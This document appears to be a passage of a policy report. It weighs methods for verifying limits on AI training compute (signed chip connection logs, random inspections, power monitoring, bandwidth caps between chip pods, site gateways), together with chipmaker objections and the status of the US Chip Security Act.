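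AI chips exchange far too much data to sign every message, but they could sign hourly totals. A signed hash in PeerReview takes 156 bytes. If each of 100,000 chips sent one to each of its 40 peers every hour, the records would grow by about 15 gigabytes a day.

The signatures would also protect an honest developer. If a chip failed and its log was lost, the developer could use its peers' records to show what the failed chip had exchanged with them. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping log entries for months, which would be long enough to cover a 54-day training run if the auditor collected the entries soon afterwards.

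PeerReview can detect misbehaviour only if the effects reach at least one honest computer. If two dishonest computers exchange data and both leave it out of their logs, nobody else has evidence of the exchange. This is less of a problem in the systems Haeberlen and colleagues designed PeerReview for, where the computers belong to different owners. In an AI data centre, one developer may control every chip. Comparing the records from both ends of a connection is then useful only if the developer cannot control what the chips record.

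PeerReview was tested on a file system, an email system and a system for broadcasting data to many computers. Checking for every possible fault became impractical beyond a few hundred computers, but PeerReview could cover many more by accepting a small chance of missing a fault. It has not been tested on AI chips.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

An auditor who doubts the logs could inspect some of the chips in person. In Shavit's proposal, chips save fingerprints of their weights at random times, about once every ten days in his main example. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of the owner's stock and examine them at the data centre or a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and collect its fingerprints to compare with the developer's training records.

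The number of inspections depends on what share of the stock a hidden run uses. If the share is *q*, one random inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *q*. The probability that at least one of *s* inspections finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)ˢ

If a hidden run uses 1 per cent of the stock, 300 inspections have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of its chips. This holds for any stock much larger than the sample, whether 100,000 chips or 10 million.

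| Share of the stock used by the hidden run | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 16.4% (16,384 chips out of 100,000) | 17 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Shavit also allows for the chance that an inspected chip has not yet saved a fingerprint. If a chip saves *f* fingerprints a day on average, the probability that it has saved at least one in *t* days is 1 − e^(−*ft*). With an average of one fingerprint every ten days, the probability is 95 per cent after 30 days.

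He applies the method to a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 314 H100s running at full speed for a year. If the owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Using fewer chips for longer would help the developer very little, because inspectors would have more time to find them.

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

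A fingerprint from early in a run proves little, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the compute threshold. Shavit therefore limits his guarantee to runs that use at least twice the threshold.

Connection records would make each inspection more useful because, unlike a fingerprint, they would show which chips to check next. Tracing a cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 500 rounds of inspections if the chips formed a single ring and inspectors followed it in both directions, but fewer than 20 if they formed a balanced tree. In each round, inspectors could request the signed logs of the chips' peers and check only some of those chips in person.

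Connection records would also cover short runs better. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the stock for only a week, about half its chips would have saved no fingerprint, and 300 inspections would have only a 78 per cent chance of finding evidence. With hourly connection records, every chip in the run would have evidence, which would bring the chance back to 95 per cent. Inspectors would still need a declaration to compare the records with. For example, a chip declared idle would stand out if it had exchanged hundreds of gigabytes an hour with other chips.

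These probabilities depend above all on accurate logs and a complete register. If half the chips in the 1 per cent example had false logs that inspectors could not recognise, the probability of detection would again fall to 78 per cent. Gaps in the register could lower it further. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 for a hidden run, but the register leaves out 900 of those 1,000. Three hundred inspections would then have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other 100. If the register left out all 1,000, random sampling from it could not find any of them.

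The developer must also be unable to predict which chips inspectors will choose, or to move or alter those chips before the inspectors arrive. Shavit suggests that AI companies practise inspections with governments and nonprofit organisations, partly to estimate the cost better.

### Exchanges through host processors and storage

Chips can exchange data without a direct link, either through a server's main processor (the host) or through a storage server that one group of chips writes to and another reads from. A log of direct links alone would miss both. O'Gara and colleagues expect the route through the host to slow training, and suggest that adding delay to the chips' connection with the host might discourage its use further.

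A more general solution is to record at more points, including the chip's connection to the host, the network cards and the storage servers. An auditor could then check whether the totals add up. If a chip sent 500 gigabytes to its host in an hour, and the network and storage records accounted for 420, the developer would have to explain the other 80. The gap may be legitimate, since the host itself uses some of the data. Many of the necessary counters already exist, but this check is untested as a way to find missing exchanges between AI chips.

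Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which could provide records that don't depend on the host's software. Taps between individual chips would cover the most traffic but would be the hardest to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also suggests tapping the network between accelerators, as an extra layer of protection behind its gateway at the data centre's boundary. Both the gateway and the taps are still designs.

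Work that leaves no connection records still uses electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current supplied to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop-shaped sensor that fits around a cable. Kimpson used 23.4 hours of recordings to build a monitor that learns the patterns of permitted work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match them. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

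Such a monitor could show an auditor that a supposedly idle chip was busy, but not which other chips it was working with. It also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if this recording included training, the monitor could miss hidden training.

Such measurements could also support compute accounting. Baker and colleagues list three possible signs of undeclared work: declared jobs take longer than they should, chips use more power than those jobs need, and detailed power readings do not match the declared work. Power use is hard to convert into an amount of computation because a chip may use from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its computing capacity, depending on the job. The method is therefore better at finding large gaps than small ones.

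### A few compromised devices

A developer could hide a connection between two groups of chips by falsifying only some of the logs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry combined gradients between clusters that the developer reports as separate. The honest chips would correctly record their exchanges with the compromised devices, but the link between the groups would be missing, so the auditor would see two groups with no obvious gaps in their records.

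Random inspections are a poor way to find so few devices. If four devices out of 100,000 were compromised, 300 inspections would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, inspectors would have to check more than half the devices.

An independent recorder on the route between the two groups would be more useful. If a network switch recorded heavy traffic between them and the chips did not, the auditor would know that some of the records were wrong. Inspectors could also concentrate on the devices with connections outside their own group, since there are usually far fewer of these. Low-communication training makes both approaches harder because the groups exchange much less data.

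Tamper-evident enclosures, which show permanent signs if anyone opens them, could make the devices themselves harder to compromise. Petrie and Aarne consider such enclosures sufficient for checking past work, because an owner could not tamper with many devices without being caught. But an owner who needs to compromise only a few devices has a much better chance of escaping a random check, so inspectors might have to examine every enclosure on the devices that connect groups.

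A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip when it detects an attack, without an inspector's visit and ideally before the attacker can copy the private key. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, and technicians would need a way to make ordinary repairs without setting off the enclosure. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved design problem, so neither the auditor nor the owner can rely on them yet.

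The recording devices also need protection. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides have examined, with regular inspections of a random sample. The owner could scan the devices for spying equipment, and the verifier could use tamper-evident cameras to watch for interference. Staff might also report tampering through a whistleblower programme. This could help even if only a few devices were tampered with, although very few people might then need to know about it.

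### Unregistered chips

An unregistered chip should appear in the log of any registered chip it exchanges data with. A cluster made up entirely of unregistered chips would leave no such evidence, so auditors need another way to find out which chips exist.

Shavit proposes starting the register at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below, the scale he considers necessary for efficient training. An international body could count the chips leaving these factories, follow them to their first owners and update the register whenever someone resold or destroyed one. Random inspections would check whether owners still had their registered chips.

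The register would have gaps from the beginning. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and governments may be unable to locate or modify all of them. He also expects to exempt some chips, such as those used for education and small research projects. Smuggling adds to these gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 27 clusters of 16,384 chips.

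The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them. One option in the bill is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the audits should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The bill would help establish where chips are, but it does not require them to record which other chips they communicate with.

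In November 2026, legislators were still considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him the company could implement them.

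Inspectors could also look for chips that are missing from the register. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a building's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. They also mention satellite images and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. These methods have been useful in other fields, but Baker and colleagues class them as supplements because a determined owner could evade each one.

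### Traffic that makes groups look joined

Accurate records can still mislead an auditor. If a developer disguises its jobs by sending meaningless data between them, the logs at both ends will match and the signatures will be valid.

An auditor could treat joined groups of chips as one job unless the developer proved otherwise. Adding meaningless traffic would then only make the developer's jobs look larger. But the rule could be unfair to honest developers, since two permitted jobs might together appear to cross a threshold. Developers would need a practical way to show that the jobs were separate.

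Shavit's fingerprints could help show whether two groups of chips trained separate models. The developer would provide the training records for both groups, and the auditor would re-run short segments of the training on a small set of chips that both sides trusted. If these chips could reproduce each group's weights without data from the other group, the auditor would have good evidence that the groups had trained separate models. The developer could keep the weights and training data secret from the auditor, because only the trusted chips would process them.

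This answer also needs more research. A repeated segment will not match the original exactly because hardware behaviour varies slightly, so the auditor has to allow some error. Researchers have found ways to forge training records that pass an earlier version of the test. Shavit leaves open how to design an efficient and provably secure test.

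## Limiting connections or monitoring the cluster boundary instead

A regulator could restrict the connections between chips, or monitor only the data that enters and leaves a site, instead of recording which chips communicate. Suppose a developer has a site with ten 72-chip racks and declares that each rack runs its own copy of a model for customers. An auditor wants to know whether the developer is instead using all 720 chips to train one model.

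Training a model requires far more communication between racks than running it for customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters produce a gradient of about 1.3 terabytes. If a training step took ten seconds, each rack would have to send about 134 gigabytes per second and receive as much. To run the model for customers, a 72-chip rack would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second. The training traffic would use less than 1 per cent of a Vera Rubin rack's scale-out bandwidth, so ordinary equipment would not prevent the training.

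### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to network with chips outside the group. The manufacturer would build in the restriction, for example by giving each chip a permanent list of the other members' public keys. A chip would then open fast links only to chips on its list. It would still need a slower connection for loading models and receiving customers' requests.

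If each of the ten racks were a fixed set, the developer could not train one model on all of them at normal speed. The auditor would need proof of which set each chip belonged to and assurance that nobody had tampered with the chips, but would not need logs of the chips' activity.

Failed chips are a practical problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, uses Meta's Llama 3 run to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 29 days. If each failure destroyed a chip and nobody could replace it, the rack would lose about 12 chips in a year. Many failures are less serious, but the rack would still shrink over time.

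The manufacturer could include spare chips in each set, although the owner might use the spares to enlarge the cluster. The manufacturer could also sign a new list whenever a chip failed. The owner would then have to prove that the old chip was out of service, and whoever held the signing key could use it to enlarge the set.

An adjustable cap avoids some of this difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which encrypted links would let a regulator limit how many accelerators an owner can connect, without specifying which ones. A technician could replace a failed chip as long as the total stayed within the limit. The regulator could later raise the limit for a developer it trusted.

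But limiting how many peers each chip has does not limit the size of the cluster. If tensor parallelism covers eight chips and each chip also has two neighbours in a ring, no chip needs more than nine peers, however many racks the ring passes through. A limit of 71 peers per chip would therefore let the developer join all ten racks. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the whole connected group, and the chips would need a shared list of its members.

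The cap would also need a rule about how often a group's members can change. If a chip could leave one group and join another every hour, it could carry model updates between them without exceeding the limit. A waiting period would slow this, but it would also delay repairs.

### Bandwidth limits between groups

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, which they call pods. Chips could communicate at full speed within a pod, but special network equipment would allow only enough traffic between pods for users' requests and the model's answers.

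They base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model for most of its training:

1. The model's gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a pod needs about 6.2 seconds to process its share of a batch. Ordinary data-parallel training therefore requires about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
2. A pod running the model could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this requires 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training.
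3. Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could synchronise a hundred times less often and compress each update a hundredfold, which would reduce the requirement for training to about 13 megabytes per second.
4. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second, in each direction. This is enough for inference and about a hundred times too slow for the reduced training traffic.

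A developer might try to get around the limit with pipeline parallelism, putting different layers of the model in different pods. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with hundredfold compression, 128 pods would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training.

Under the limit, loading the model into a pod would also take about 75 days. They therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could synchronise the pods during these periods, but would have to train for about 28,000 steps between synchronisations, compared with 500 in DiLoCo's main experiment.

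Faster inference has made it harder to choose a limit since Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. They assumed that each chip would read about 310 tokens per second, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 2026 estimate uses 10,000. At that rate, a rack would need 1.4 megabytes per second, more than ten times the suggested limit. For DeepSeek-R1, training traffic reduced by the same factor of 10,000 would be only about nine times inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart think that compression could shrink a token to less than one bit, which would widen that gap again.

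Images are larger than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured image generation at up to about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below their alert level but well above Scher and Thiergart's limit.

Training is harder to block for small models because their updates are smaller. At four bits per parameter, an update to a 671-billion-parameter model is about 336 gigabytes and would take 31 days to exchange at 125 kilobytes per second. An update to a 10-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours. If each training step took ten seconds, the developer could synchronise every 4,000 steps, which might be often enough for some useful training.

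A bandwidth limit also does little to restrict training that consists mainly of inference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that spends most of its compute on generating synthetic training data. The pods could generate this data at full speed, since the limit leaves enough bandwidth to send text.

The limit proves that pods cannot exchange data quickly if the throttled connection is each pod's only link to the outside. An inspector would have to check for extra cables and hidden radio equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest placing each pod in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, because even 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could support distributed training.

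Existing hardware may be enough to enforce such a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units to limit the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit that holds chips in a rack. Because data processing units have their own processors, the limit could run separately from the server's software. It would not cover data that left the tray over NVLink or through another card. In the ten-rack example, the chips in each rack could still work together over NVLink, but the auditor would have to make sure that no other card connected the racks.

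### Taps on the cables leaving a site

The design by Cankaya and colleagues places no limit on the chips. It would put a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, and create a record that the developer could not later change:

1. The gateway rewrites any packet fields that could carry hidden messages and sends packets on at fixed times, so that the developer cannot signal through their timing.
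2. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Both sides can note when each hash arrived.
3. The developer stores the original data and a table of the prompts and answers that each hash covers.
4. The verifier later chooses a hash, and the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust.
5. The facility runs the declared work again and hashes the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the verifier has good evidence that the declaration was accurate.

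Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each. If the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The developer has to send both prompts to the facility to reproduce that hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors inside the gateway. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let each side check the other's work. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

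If the verifier checks enough hashes, the developer has to account for more of the chips' time, which leaves less for hidden work. The gateway is meant to make it infeasible to take the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables, but it does not directly prevent that work inside the site.

Some results could still get out. Inference does not always give the same answer twice, so the facility has to accept small differences, and a developer could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 busy GPUs, that would total 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making inference more repeatable would reduce this leak.

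A gateway at the edge of the site would not show whether the ten racks worked together, because traffic between them would never reach it. Separate taps around each rack could show this, but if the developer later used the racks for permitted training, it would have to store about 116 petabytes a day, since each rack would send 134 gigabytes per second. Hourly connection records would take up only about 44 megabytes a day if each of the 720 chips had 40 peers.

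The design also covers only declared sites. If the developer had an eleventh rack in a secret building, that rack would have no gateway. Cankaya and colleagues treat undeclared chips as out of scope.

### What each approach would show about the ten racks

| Approach | If the developer tried to train one model on all ten racks | Claim it could support | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set for each rack | The chips would refuse fast links between racks | No rack can train at full speed with another | Secure functions in every chip |
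| Bandwidth limit around each rack | Exchanging updates would take far too long for a large model | Racks cannot exchange large amounts of data | Throttled network equipment, cameras and inspections |
| Tap around the whole site | Training could continue, and the tap would not record traffic between racks | Data crossing the boundary matches declared work | A gateway on every outside cable and a trusted facility |
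| Connection records | Training could continue, but the records would join the racks into one group of 720 chips | Which chips exchanged data, and how much | Trusted recording on the chips or network equipment |

An auditor who used only the site-wide tap might still notice if the developer declared ten busy inference racks but the site produced few answers, which would mean the chips had time for something else. The auditor could not tell from this whether the chips had run one hidden job on all 720 chips or ten hidden jobs on 72 chips each.

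### Cost, lead time and intrusion

Scher and Thiergart estimate that bandwidth limits would take less than two years to get ready and could work with chips already in use, because the changes are to the network. They expect the equipment to cost little to develop. The larger costs would be inspections, physical security and the loss of any image or video services that the limit blocked.

A fixed set built into new chips would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to replace most existing chips. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Connection records that relied on such hardware would take about as long. Operators could start keeping ordinary logs much sooner, but those would be weak evidence against the operators themselves.

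Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, the developer might have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. They estimate that this is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, even assuming very inefficient storage. The trusted facility is a bigger obstacle, since Scher and Thiergart think establishing one could take years of collaboration.

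Checking a bandwidth limit reveals little about a developer's work, because inspectors can examine the cables and switches without seeing the model, its training data or the code. Some developers may still object to having inspectors and cameras in the building.

The gateway sends the verifier only hashes, but hashes of very short messages can leak information. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. Connection records contain no text, but they reveal more than the hashes do about how the developer has divided a model.

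### Recording compared with restriction

The main argument for recording is that it does not restrict legitimate large clusters. A developer with permission to train on 100,000 chips could do so without asking for faster links or a larger set. Restrictions on connections can also affect inference. The DeepSeek-V3 system described earlier used 352 GPUs to run one copy of the model, so it would not fit in a 72-chip pod. A regulator could allow larger pods, but each pod could then do more training.

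Records also remain useful when training methods change. A bandwidth limit depends on the gap between the traffic needed for training and for inference, so a regulator may have to revise it every time developers find a way to train with less traffic. With records, an auditor could reanalyse old data using a lower volume threshold, as long as the chips had recorded the smaller exchanges.

The main argument against recording is that it detects a violation only after the violation has begun. If an auditor collected logs once a month, a 54-day run could be more than half finished before anyone examined them. By the end of the run, the developer could have copied the weights to places the auditor did not know about. Penalties might deter a company, but they are less likely to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage.

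Recording also needs trusted hardware, because an inspector who can see that a network cable is missing still cannot see whether a chip has left an entry out of its log. Fixed sets have the same weakness. Bandwidth limits rely less on the chips' own security but need much more access to the building.

Restrictions that are easy to install can also be easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state leaving a treaty could switch the fast connections back on. They see some benefit in this, because states may be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave. A limit built into the chips would be harder to reverse, but also harder to adjust if regulators set it badly.

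A regulator could require bandwidth limits at sites declared for inference only, and connection records at sites with permission to train. The ten racks in the example would then have slow links between them, and the developer would have to apply for a different arrangement before training on all 720 chips.

### Chipmakers' objections to mandatory controls

The chip industry's objections have mostly concerned location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, opposed the US Chip Security Act, which would require safeguards against smuggling. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, the association called such safeguards "complex, costly, and unproven" and said rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. Some chip companies also argued that the bill would unduly restrict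 their foreign sales.

Similar objections would apply to connection records. A location check can simply establish where one chip is, while a peer log needs secure identities on many devices and reveals more about a customer's work. Foreign customers might worry that the US government could obtain the logs. Keeping the logs on the customer's premises or disclosing only the cluster's size would partly address this concern.

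The objection that tracking is infeasible is now harder to defend. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that newer cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and checks their locations using server data and communication delays. However, this requirement concerns GPU location, so it does not show that secure peer logs would be practical.

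### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill.

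According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would set rules requiring either location tracking or monitored inventories for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the department up to a year to impose this requirement and let it choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report possible diversions, and that the department would have to study further methods.

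None of these duties requires a chip to record which other chips it communicates with, or an owner to report the size of a cluster. They also apply only to chips that leave the United States, so a developer could connect ten racks in Texas without creating any record under the bill. Two other export bills were due to go into the same defence package. As Faisal describes them, one would restrict sales of advanced chips and remote access to them, and the other would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

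Connection records could still help achieve the bill's purpose. Chips that exchange data over NVLink are usually in the same rack, so if one chip in a 72-chip rack passed a location check, signed NVLink records could provide evidence of where the other 71 were. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether that evidence was reliable enough.
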